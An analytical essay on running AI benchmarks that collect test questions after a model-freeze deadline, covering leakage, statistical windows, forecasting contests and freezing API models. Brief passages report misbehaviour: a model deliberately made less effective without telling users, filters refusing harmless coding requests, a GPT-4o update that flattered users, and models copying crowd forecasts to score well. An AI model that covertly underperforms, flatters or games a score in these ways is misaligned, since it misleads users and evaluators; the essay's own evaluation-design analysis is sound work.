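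The remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and record the forecasts, a design called prospective ground truth. The date condition is also looser for forecasts, because only the answer has to be new (F < a). The question can be old, since knowing that an election is coming doesn't reveal the winner.

| Leak | Freezing | Running offline | Similarity screening | A gap after the deadline |
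|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer older than the question | No | No | Partly, if the search finds the older answer | Partly, for answers only slightly older |
| Near copies of older questions | No | No | Partly | No |
| Answer stated in the question | No | No | Only by comparing each question with its own answer | No |
| Training after the stated cutoff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lookup on the web | No | Yes | No | No, and more answers will be online |
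| Lookup in the supplied files | No | No, organisers have to remove the answers | No | No |
| Leaks in backtests | Yes, if the events and the choice of questions come before the outcome is known | Partly, it stops searches but not memory | No | Partly, for outcomes settled before anyone announced them |

### Leakage or learning

A question is new to a frozen model if the question, its answer and any text similar enough to give the answer away, such as a near copy, all date from after the freeze. People disagree about how similar a text has to be to count.

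Sculley and colleagues want tests of "novelty-based generalization", meaning success on problems unlike any the model or its developers have encountered. They picture a small ring around every training example and allow no test question inside any ring. They leave open how to measure similarity and how large the rings should be.

Sculley and colleagues' own examples of post-deadline data collection don't meet their standard of novelty. The WSDM Cup drew its practice data and its final test from the same website, and the K Prize used ordinary software bugs, which tend to resemble earlier ones. Collecting questions after a deadline produces new examples of a familiar kind. That is closer to the traditional held-out test, which Sculley and colleagues consider inadequate for generative AI, than to a novel one.

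The opposing view is that models are supposed to learn from similar problems in training. A programmer who has fixed a hundred date bugs will fix the next one faster, and this isn't considered cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection, that developers may want to cover every common task in training, and that a model that has practised whatever people ask for is useful even if it handles other tasks badly. They reply that developers should then say that this is their aim, and that even very good coverage of known tasks may not give a model the ability to handle new kinds.

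Whether similarity distorts a score depends on what the user's own questions are like. Suppose a model answers a share A₁ of questions correctly when its training data includes a near copy, and a share A₀ when it doesn't. Let s be the share of test questions with near copies, and u the share of the user's questions with near copies. If the two sets are otherwise equally hard, then:

test score − user's success rate = (s − u) × (A₁ − A₀)

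With A₁ = 80 percent, A₀ = 50 percent, s = 0.7 and u = 0.2, the test overstates the model's usefulness by 15 percentage points. If s and u are equal, it doesn't overstate it, however much the near copies help. A test made from new bugs in public projects may therefore be accurate for people who work on such projects, but overstate the model's usefulness to a company whose private code resembles nothing on the web. Removing all the familiar questions would make the test understate the model's usefulness to people who work on public projects.

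Experiments have had mixed results on whether the benefit of near copies carries over to other tests. In the MuSR experiments with Olmo 3, scores on a related test of detective stories stayed flat. But the model started out close to random guessing on that test, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. After training on variants of MBPP exercises, the same model's score on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, rose from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. This suggests that it learned to program, at least for small tasks. Training on texts about similar subjects produced no such gains.

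Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tried to separate recall from general knowledge. They gave two Claude models the text of a bug report, without any code, and asked which files the fix would change. They compared SWE-bench Verified with bugs from five other popular Python projects in a collection called BeetleBox, and with two monthly sets from SWE-rebench. The results for Claude 3.5 were:

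| Source of the bugs | Named every changed file, from the report alone | Named at least one, from the report alone | Named at least one, given a list of the project's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models probably trained on SWE-bench Verified tasks, because general knowledge of open-source software should have helped with the other popular projects too. Some of the gap in the first column probably has other causes, though. Fixes in the other collections more often seem to change several files, which makes it harder to name them all. Once Claude 3.5 had the list of files, it did slightly better on the January SWE-rebench bugs than on SWE-bench Verified. Much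 of its advantage on SWE-bench Verified may therefore have come from familiarity with the file names in the benchmark's 12 projects, which it could have learned from their public code without seeing the tasks.

A programming assistant can legitimately learn how Django's files are organised, but it is leakage if the assistant has learned which file developers changed to fix the bug in a particular test question. Comparing results across different projects can't separate the two kinds of knowledge. Comparing old and new bugs from the same projects would separate them better, because knowing how the files are organised should help with old and new bugs alike.

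Even randomly generated questions can favour a model that has practised similar ones. Musawi and Lu tested models on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. In December 2024, GPT-4o correctly handled 82 percent of English texts with a shift of three places, but only 34 percent with a shift of nine. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to contamination, because a shift of three is the most common in examples on the web. With random letters instead of English words, the model managed only 16 and 18 percent. They also attribute the gap between English and random letters to memorised words, but someone decoding English by hand can guess a word from a few of its letters too. More practice with one shift gives a model a narrow skill, which doesn't mean that it has seen the test questions.

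Organisers can run a contest without settling the dispute. They can publish the closest older match they found for each question, and report one score for all questions and another for those without a close match. The second score will probably be lower even for a model that has memorised nothing, because easier questions are more likely to have near copies. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also testing each model on a related benchmark, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves on one benchmark but not on the related one, the improvement is probably narrow.

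## How long to wait for the test data

When organisers discard faulty questions, or report a separate score for questions without a close older match, they base each score on fewer questions. They can collect more by waiting longer after the freeze, but in the meantime developers release better models and people lose interest in results about old ones.

### What a longer window adds

Suppose that a source yields r usable items a month, each a question with a reliable answer, and that the collection window lasts T months. The organisers then have n = rT items. If a model would solve a share p of such items in the long run, the standard error of its score is:

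SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error. In a hypothetical contest with 50 usable items a month, a model that solves 7.5 percent of them has a margin of about 5 percentage points after two months and 3 after six.

| Window | Items | Margin for a model that solves 7.5% | Margin for a model that solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 | ±7.3 points | ±13.9 points |
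| 2 months | 100 | ±5.2 points | ±9.8 points |
| 4 months | 200 | ±3.7 points | ±6.9 points |
| 6 months | 300 | ±3.0 points | ±5.7 points |
| 12 months | 600 | ±2.1 points | ±4.0 points |

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as long. In this example, the second month narrows the weaker model's margin by 2.1 points, while the second half of the year narrows it by only 0.9. Two months is still too short for a model this weak, because with a margin of 5 points you can't distinguish a model that solves one problem in 40 from one that solves one in 8.

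### Comparing models on the same items

Organisers who only want to know which of two models is better need fewer items, provided that both models attempt the same ones. Let b be the share of items that only model A solves, and c the share that only model B solves. The difference between the scores is b − c, and its standard error is:

SE(A − B) = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Items that both models solve, or that both fail, drop out of the formula. Suppose that A solves 10 percent of the items and B solves 5 percent, with 4 percent solved by both, 6 percent by A alone and 1 percent by B alone. With about 104 items, the 95 percent margin of error equals the 5-point gap. If the models were tested on separate items, each would need about 211. At 50 items a month for each model, using the same items takes about two months instead of four. Both figures are minimums, because a contest of that size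 would detect the gap only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, organisers need about twice as many items.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is a real example. It collects probabilities of future events from AI models and people and gives each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compares members of the public with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. On 498 forecasts, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 (95 percent interval 0.076 to 0.116), and the public's scored 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141).

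The intervals overlap, but the p-value for the difference was below 0.001 because the groups answered the same questions. With separate questions, it would have been about 0.08. Using shared questions helped at least as much as tripling the number of forecasts would have.

Small differences still take a lot of data to detect. With 6,389 forecasts, the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran from 0.117 to 0.129, about a quarter as wide as with 498 forecasts. Even so, Karger and colleagues couldn't clearly separate Claude's score of 0.123 from GPT-4-Turbo's 0.126 (p = 0.096).

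### Items that repeat one another

These calculations treat items as independent, but many aren't. ForecastBench includes questions about whether a figure such as an inflation rate will have risen after 7 days, 30 days, 90 days and longer periods up to ten years. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that such questions can depend on one another even when researchers count them separately. For example, one jump in prices could settle several of the inflation questions.

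If the items fall into groups of m, and two items from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose that 300 software bugs come from 30 projects, ten from each, and that ρ is 0.2 because a model that handles one bug in a project tends to handle the others. The 300 bugs then give only as much precision as 107 independent ones, and the margin of error for the model that scores 7.5 percent goes back up from 3 points to 5.

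Waiting longer hardly helps if the same projects keep supplying the bugs. After a year the organisers would have 600 bugs, 20 from each project, but these would give only as much precision as 125 independent bugs. With k projects, n_eff can never exceed k/ρ, which is 150 here. Adding more projects would help much more. The problem is usually milder for comparisons between models, because a project that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other too.

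Weighting can also reduce the effective number of questions. ForecastBench gives its two categories equal weight. Software generates the "dataset" questions from statistics, and the "market" questions come from forecasting websites. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters but only 57 resolved market questions. If scores vary equally in both categories, the average of the two category scores is as precise as a simple average over 4 / (1/521 + 1/57) ≈ 206 questions. Doubling the number of dataset questions would help very little, because the market questions, which resolve more slowly, limit the precision of the overall score.

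### How quickly a frozen model ages

Developers keep improving their models while organisers collect test items. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), an average gain of about 10 points a month. If organisers had frozen the leading models in March and published a ranking in November, readers would have learned almost nothing from it about the models then on sale.

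ForecastBench scores have changed far more slowly. In 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a result would be out of date by about 0.002 after a 50-day wait, which is a third of the margin that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with 6,389 forecasts.

Organisers can weigh ageing against precision if they know roughly how fast scores are rising. Let g be the monthly gain of the best models, and suppose that readers want to use the frozen model's score as an estimate of what the best model can do on the day the results come out. The expected squared error then has one part from chance and one from ageing:

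error² = p(1 − p) / (rT) + (gT)²

The error is smallest when:

T = ∛(p(1 − p) / (2rg²))

At that point gT equals SE/√2, which gives a simple rule: stop collecting when the frozen models have fallen behind by about 70 percent of the standard error. For a model that solves half the items, with 50 items a month, the best windows are:

| Monthly gain of the best models | Best window | Items | Standard error | Points behind at the end |
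|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.6 months | 232 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 points | 1.8 months | 92 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 points | 0.6 months | 31 | 8.9 | 6.3 |

In the last case no window works well, so the organisers would need a source that produces many more items a month, or another kind of test.

The formula assumes steady progress, but scores often jump when a company releases a new model. It also assumes that readers care about the newest models. A hospital that plans to run one open-weight model for three years wants to know how good that model is, and other models' progress during the test doesn't make the measurement less accurate. The same is true for a researcher testing whether a particular model had memorised an old benchmark.

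### Gaps and late answers

The collection window is only part of the wait. Organisers may leave a gap between the deadline and the first item they accept, they may have to wait for answers after the last item, and then they have to score the entries. A gap makes the models older without adding items, so organisers need a good reason to leave one, such as excluding answers that somebody wrote shortly before the corresponding question.

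In forecasting, the gap also determines how hard the test is. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the AI Weather Quest, a contest in which teams predict the weather several weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the forecasts cover days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32, so more than two weeks pass before the first day that counts. Without this gap, teams could earn points for ordinary short-range forecasts.

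A few days of extra information can make forecasts more accurate. In Dominus's figures for 3,175 market questions, the market's own probability had an average Brier score of 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due. Ten days earlier, the score was 0.0843, about 10 percent worse.

Late answers are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that users report R bugs a month and that the time to a fix follows an exponential distribution with a mean of τ months. If organisers accept reports for T months and then wait another s months for fixes, the number of fixed bugs is:

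R × [T − τe^(−s/τ)(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

If 50 bugs are reported each month and a fix takes two months on average, only 72 of the 150 bugs reported in a three-month window are fixed by the time it closes. If the organisers wait one more month without accepting new reports, 103 are fixed. If they keep accepting reports during that month, 114 out of 200 are fixed.

Stopping at three months gives the most biased selection, because the test covers only 48 percent of the reported bugs, mainly those that programmers fixed quickly. Waiting another month without accepting new reports raises the share to 69 percent. Accepting new reports during that month yields the most items, but the test then covers only 57 percent of the reported bugs. A cleaner solution is to give every bug the same time limit, for example by using only bugs that programmers fix within a month of the report. Over the same four months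 this would leave about 59 bugs, but the organisers could state exactly what kind of bug the score applies to.

Some organisers use provisional answers instead of waiting for final ones. ECMWF scores forecasts of most variables against the initial release of its weather record. ForecastBench, as Karger and colleagues described it in 2025, compared a model's forecast on an unresolved market question with the current crowd forecast, then switched to the real outcome once it was known.

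The initial weather record should be close to the final one, but a crowd forecast is a much weaker substitute for the actual outcome, because models can score well by agreeing with the crowd or even copying its forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied the market probability in their prompt. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those probabilities and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

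### CASP and CAFA

For decades, biologists have run contests in which the answers become available only after teams submit their predictions. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. At the organisers' request, laboratories suggest molecules whose structures they are about to determine or haven't yet published. The organisers give the teams only each molecule's sequence of building blocks.

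According to CASP (2026), the organisers of the seventeenth round released targets from late April to the end of July and had planned to end the prediction season on 31 August. It was over by 11 September. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experiments, and the results came out at the end of November, about seven months after the first target. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories.

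Within that season, each target has its own deadline. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, teams that use human judgement usually get two weeks per target, and automatic servers get 72 hours for the targets reserved for them. The organisers expected 50 to 100 targets over 13 weeks.

The laboratories limit how long CASP can wait. CASP asks them not to publish a structure, even in a preprint or a conference talk, until the prediction phase ends. Scientists have strong reasons to publish early, so CASP offers them co-authorship of papers in a special journal issue. It also planned shorter deadlines for some RNA and DNA targets, because laboratories can determine those structures quickly.

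CASP teams submit a separate prediction for each target, so they can switch to a better method partway through the season. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* notes that many did so in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 came out during the sixteenth round. This keeps the contest more up to date than one that freezes methods at the start, but a team's total score may combine results from two quite different methods.

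CASP has at most 100 targets spread over several categories, so each ranking is based on few targets. That can be enough because every team attempts the same targets, and because assessors measure how closely a prediction matches the experiment, which gives more information than a pass or a fail.

The organisers of the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation (CAFA) have less control over which answers they get. They publish a large set of proteins, wait while laboratories establish the functions of some of them, and then score the predictions for those proteins. Sculley and colleagues report that 1,625 teams took part in CAFA 5 and that the final evaluation came months after the deadline.

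The organisers can't choose which proteins laboratories will study, so popular proteins are likely to dominate the test. An early evaluation can also penalise correct predictions. If a protein has four functions and a model predicts all four, but laboratories have confirmed only one by the scoring date, the other three predictions look like errors. Waiting longer reduces this problem, and it is easy for CAFA because the organisers store predictions and don't have to keep any models running. They could publish a ranking after a few months and score the same predictions again years later.

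### Live forecasting contests and repeated rounds

Forecasting researchers have argued for years about whether to test forecasts by waiting for new events or by hiding part of an existing record. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) reviews 17 major contests, of which only three were live, meaning they used events that had not yet happened. The rest hid known data, which has the same advantages and risks as a backtest. Entrants in a live contest can use the latest information, but the organisers have to collect new data as it appears.

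Entrants in one of the live contests forecast the number of visits to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) gives the forecast period as days 12 to 42 after the end of the available data, while the 2021 review gives days 3 to 65. Either way, there was a gap before the first scored day. With that many pages, the organizers didn't need a long window to get enough data points, but a holiday or a major news story could have affected thousands of pages at once.

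A single window can also fall in an unrepresentative season. *The future of forecasting competitions* gives the example of electricity demand, where testing a method on one summer week reveals little about its accuracy in winter. It makes the same criticism of M5, a 2020 retail sales contest that covered 28 days. Collecting 50 items in each of four seasons may therefore be better than collecting 200 in one month.

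M6, a live contest on financial markets, spread its test over about a year. In 2022 and 2023, teams forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank by their returns, submitting new forecasts every four weeks for 12 rounds. A longer test makes it harder to win through one lucky month, but entrants have to do more work. If 5 percent of the remaining teams drop out after each round, 57 percent are left for the twelfth. Weak teams are probably more likely to quit, so the average score of the remaining teams can rise even if no team improves.

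ECMWF includes a model in the totals for a 13-week period only if its team has submitted a forecast every week and used the same model throughout. The weekly requirement prevents teams from skipping weeks that look difficult, but one missed deadline removes even a good model from the ranking.

ECMWF also publishes weekly scores, which show how much better a forecast is than the historical average for that time of year. To get the total score, it adds up the errors from all the weeks first, instead of averaging the weekly scores. This stops one easy week, in which small errors make a large relative difference, from dominating the result. Suppose a forecast has an error of 8 in a week when the historical average has an error of 10, and an error of 3 in a week when the historical average has an error of 2. The weekly scores are 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 and 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, with an average of −0.15. But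 the forecast's total error is 11, against 12 for the historical average, so it did slightly better over both weeks, and its total score is 1 − 11/12, or about 0.08.

Entrants who submit their code avoid most of the extra work. *The future of forecasting competitions* recommends that organisers run the submitted code on many dates, perhaps weekly, and let teams update it every quarter. This suits contests with frozen models because each new batch of questions requires only computing time.

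Organisers can also stagger the freezes. In a contest with monthly deadlines, they could score each model on questions from the following three months. Every entrant would wait three months, but new results would appear every month. A model frozen at the end of January could be compared with one frozen at the end of February on the March and April questions, which both would answer. However, the organisers would have to run three months' worth of entries on each month's questions.

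### ForecastBench and interim scores

ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks and publishes results while many questions are still open. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the schedule in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Software picks 500 questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people in rounds that include them. Teams of AI developers see the questions only on the due date and have 24 hours to answer. Scoring starts after 14 days.

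A model joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. GPT-5, for example, entered the round of 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Bastani and colleagues chose this period because their analysis showed that a reliable estimate needed about that many days of results. According to Dominus's account of that analysis, rankings on market questions level off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70 percent of the models in the top quarter stay there. The 50-day rankings are therefore more useful for telling strong models from weak ones than for deciding which model is first.

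The institute can't wait for every answer, because some questions are about events years away, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Dominus found that only 57 of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved two years later.

People who don't want to wait 50 days can use a preliminary leaderboard. It uses only dataset questions and includes a model once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* shows how these early results can mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this board, but only one still did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved.

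Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in playing down the models' results. The reversal was still real, but it didn't last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, and that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them on the main board.

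Interim scores cover only questions that resolve quickly, which may favour some models. They also give people many chances to announce a result that later disappears. If organisers compare two equally good models after each of five equal batches and stop at the first difference that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, they will wrongly declare a winner about 14 percent of the time. Organisers can avoid this by naming the date of the final ranking in advance and labelling all earlier scores provisional.

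In a contest with frozen models, entrants can't use interim scores to tune their entries. The scores would also let entrants follow the contest while they wait. The K Prize's entrants got no new scores until the final results, and Konwinski allowed no submissions in the meantime.

The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. Newer models have answered different questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Organisers have to recruit people again for new questions, whereas they can rerun a frozen model.

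### Choosing a window

Organisers should start with the smallest difference between models that would matter to their readers. If two models disagree on a share d of the items, and the organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of δ, they need roughly:

n ≈ 8d / δ²

If two models disagree on 20 percent of the items, detecting a 10-point gap between them takes about 160 items, and detecting a 5-point gap takes about 640. At 50 usable items a month, that means waiting about three months for the 10-point gap and more than a year for the 5-point gap. Organisers can estimate the disagreement rate d, and the number of items they will have to discard, by running a few models on last year's questions. If the items come in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, organisers should multiply the required number of items n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

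Organisers can then add the gap, the time for answers to arrive and the time for scoring, and compare the total with the pace of progress. If the best models are likely to improve by more than δ before the results come out, the contest will still rank its entrants correctly but won't help anyone choose among current models. In that case, finding more sources is usually better than extending the window. They can also use a short window to eliminate most entries and test only the finalists for longer.

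The organiser should publish a final end date for data collection before collection starts. Extending collection because the leading entries are close will make the result more precise, but extending it because a favourite is behind will bias the result, and outsiders can't tell which reason the organiser had.

Sometimes an old test is more accurate than a new one, even if it has leaked. If leakage raises a model's score by 3 points on 1,000 old questions, of which it would otherwise solve about half, the typical error is √(3² + 1.6²) ≈ 3.4 points, where 1.6 is the standard error. A new test would need about 217 questions to do as well, and collecting them at 50 a month would take more than four months. After one month, its standard error would be about 7 points. This argument works only when the leak is small and affects all models about equally. Dekoninck and colleagues raised a model's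 accuracy by 22 points by exposing it to the test questions once, and with a leak of that size even 50 new questions would be far more accurate than the old test.

Waiting also makes little sense while a team is still developing its system. FutureSearch (2026), a company whose forecasting agent led a live tournament of 163 bots, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". It did most of its development with backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that leaks of later information make backtests hard to trust. But a team can use them to choose between versions and use live questions for the result it publishes, as FutureSearch does.

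A sealed exam is better when experts can write enough good questions and entrants trust them to keep the questions secret, because results can come within days. A long wait is easiest to justify when a lot of money depends on the result, when many people would have to keep a sealed exam secret, or when the answers don't exist yet, as with the functions of unstudied proteins.

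## Whether models behind an API can be frozen

The longer organisers wait for questions, the longer every entry has to stay unchanged after the deadline. They can keep an open-weight model unchanged just by storing a copy. A commercial model stays on its owner's machines, and the owner can update it, pass requests to a different model or withdraw it while the organisers are collecting questions.

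### What has to stay the same

The name of a commercial model refers to a whole service, and the company can change most of that service without changing the name, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Let r(i, t) be everything that handles requests to the name i at time t. A freeze at time F then requires

r(i, t) = r(i, F)

for every time t at which the organisers send a question.

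| Part | Why it matters | Who controls it behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can add answers to new questions | The company |
| Prompts | Instructions change how the model answers | The organisers, but the company may add its own |
| Tools and reference files | A search tool can find answers | The organisers, except for tools on the company's servers |
| Sampling settings | They affect how much the answers vary | The organisers, within the company's limits |
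| Filters and routing | They can block a question or send it to another model | The company |
| Harness | It affects what the model remembers between steps | The organisers, except for memory on the company's servers |
| Hardware and serving software | Small numerical differences can change a word, and then the rest of the answer | The company |

Settings can affect a score as much as the model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. An organiser who had frozen only the weights could have published either score, depending on these settings.

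Another setting, the temperature, controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5, for example, changes probabilities of 80 and 20 percent for two possible next words to 94 and 6 percent. Even with fixed settings, a model may not answer the same way twice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the calculations. A freeze can therefore keep the probabilities of different answers about the same, but it can't guarantee identical answers.

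The weights may change during the test, as long as the entrant has fixed the procedure for changing them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes leading entries that retrained their model on each puzzle's worked examples before solving it. Retraining on these examples isn't leakage, because they are part of the question.

### Three weeks of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Automatic filters screened each request, and flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or got a refusal. The company also had a policy of making the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests about developing leading AI models. Willison (2026) noted on 11 June that the company had promised to make these interventions visible after an outcry.

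The next day the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic then disabled it for all customers, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July, under the same name but with a new filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A contest with a 10 June deadline would have had no model to test two weeks later. If it had scored coding questions in July, it would have tested a different service from the one submitted. Companies rarely withdraw models because of export controls, but they routinely adjust their filters.

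Rerouting also affected test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI calculated for Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. In Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, only a separate log recorded the switch, so testers who didn't check it would have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers.

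### How stable named versions are

Some model names refer to different versions over time by design. OpenAI changed the model behind the general name GPT-4o in April 2025, which made it flatter users, and undid the change within four days. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An organiser should therefore ask for a dated version, which the company presents as fixed.

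Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints in 2025, each a single model served by one company, to see whether supposedly fixed models change. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged only large jumps. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

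If changes came at random at that rate, an entry would have about a 19 percent chance of changing during a 91-day wait like the one the K Prize planned. At least one of 20 such entries would almost certainly change in that time. During a three-day run, a single entry would have less than a 1 percent chance of changing.

However, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models that hosting companies were running. One of them, Nebius, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't freeze it unless the organisers run their own copy. ARC Prize sometimes tests open models through outside hosts, which could change them.

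Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or a 10 percent chance of a change within 91 days. The high detection threshold could also have hidden smaller changes. Microsoft's Azure service, which also hosts OpenAI's models, showed a change to GPT-4o.

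A later study seems to suggest the opposite. Each response from OpenAI's older API includes a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings throughout. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a version's responses.

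This doesn't show that the models' answers changed, because OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the codes mean. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 129 codes, yet Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in it during the second half of 2025. Many of the codes probably reflect differences between servers that hardly affect the output. But organisers can't tell which codes those are, and OpenAI is phasing the codes out.

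Small tests are even harder to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its answer to the same prompt the next day failed one test. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service, but ordinary variation between answers could easily explain a single failure.

Dated versions of a model can stay available long enough for most contests. Ristea and Mavroudis could still query an OpenAI version from May 2024 two years later, although they could only study versions that OpenAI hadn't retired. Retirement matters more after a contest, because organisers can't run a retired model on next year's questions.

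### Partial remedies

Cruz and Aji would let companies enter closed models if they commit to one version for the whole test. Cruz and Aji concede that this is only a promise and can't reveal hidden routing or undisclosed tools. A company could keep its promise about the weights and still change a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

They also recommend a short run period. This works well for a sealed test, because the organisers can run the models right after the freeze. When data is collected after the deadline, a short run does not protect against model changes during the months of collection. A company that updates its model in that time may add the material from which the organisers are making questions. A short run can also limit how much is tested. ARC Prize had so little time with *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it tested only one level of reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3.

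Asking some questions twice can reveal a change in the model during the run, but answers also vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2023 experiment in which unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time, respectively. Suppose that an unchanged model answers 5 percent of repeated questions differently and a changed model 15 percent. With 20 repeats, flagging a model after three differences would catch about 60 percent of changes and wrongly flag about 8 percent of unchanged models. With 100 repeats and a threshold of ten, it would catch about 94 percent of changes and wrongly flag about 3 percent of unchanged models, but the repeats would nearly double the number of requests in a contest with 120 questions.

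To detect changes since the deadline, organisers would have to ask the same reference questions on the day of the freeze and again at scoring. If the company has only added recent web pages to the training data, the answers may stay the same. The hourly method of Chauvin and colleagues is more sensitive and costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, returned the probabilities this method requires. A company could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model.

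No-logging agreements address a different problem, that the company receives the questions. ARC Prize reuses its questions, so it requires companies not to keep them, though it still expects limited leakage over time. It declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic kept all requests for 30 days to investigate misuse. Logging does less harm in a contest that uses each question once and then publishes it. But if a bug in the harness forces the organisers to rerun every entry, a company that kept the questions has had time to prepare. A no-logging agreement also doesn't stop a company from sending the questions to a stronger model during the run.

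Cryptographic attestation would come closest to a real freeze. The company would run the model inside a protected part of its hardware, which would sign each answer together with a record of the exact weights and configuration. Any change to either would alter the record. Ristea and Mavroudis note that this needs both the company's cooperation and equipment that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale, and that it fails if the company controls the whole attestation system.

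Until then, Cruz and Aji would rank closed models separately from open-weight ones that the organisers run themselves. Separate rankings show readers which scores depend on a company's word, though they don't detect whether a model has changed.

### ARC Prize's two tracks

ARC Prize has kept such separate rankings since 2024. Its Kaggle contest accepts only systems that run offline, and the organisers keep the final test set private. Commercial models appear on a leaderboard whose test set is called "semi-private" because the organisers send its puzzles to the companies' servers.

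| | Contest | Leaderboard for commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None | Needed to reach the model |
| Test set | Private | Semi-private |
| Compute in 2024 | One graphics processor for 12 hours, worth about $10 | Up to $10,000 in API fees |
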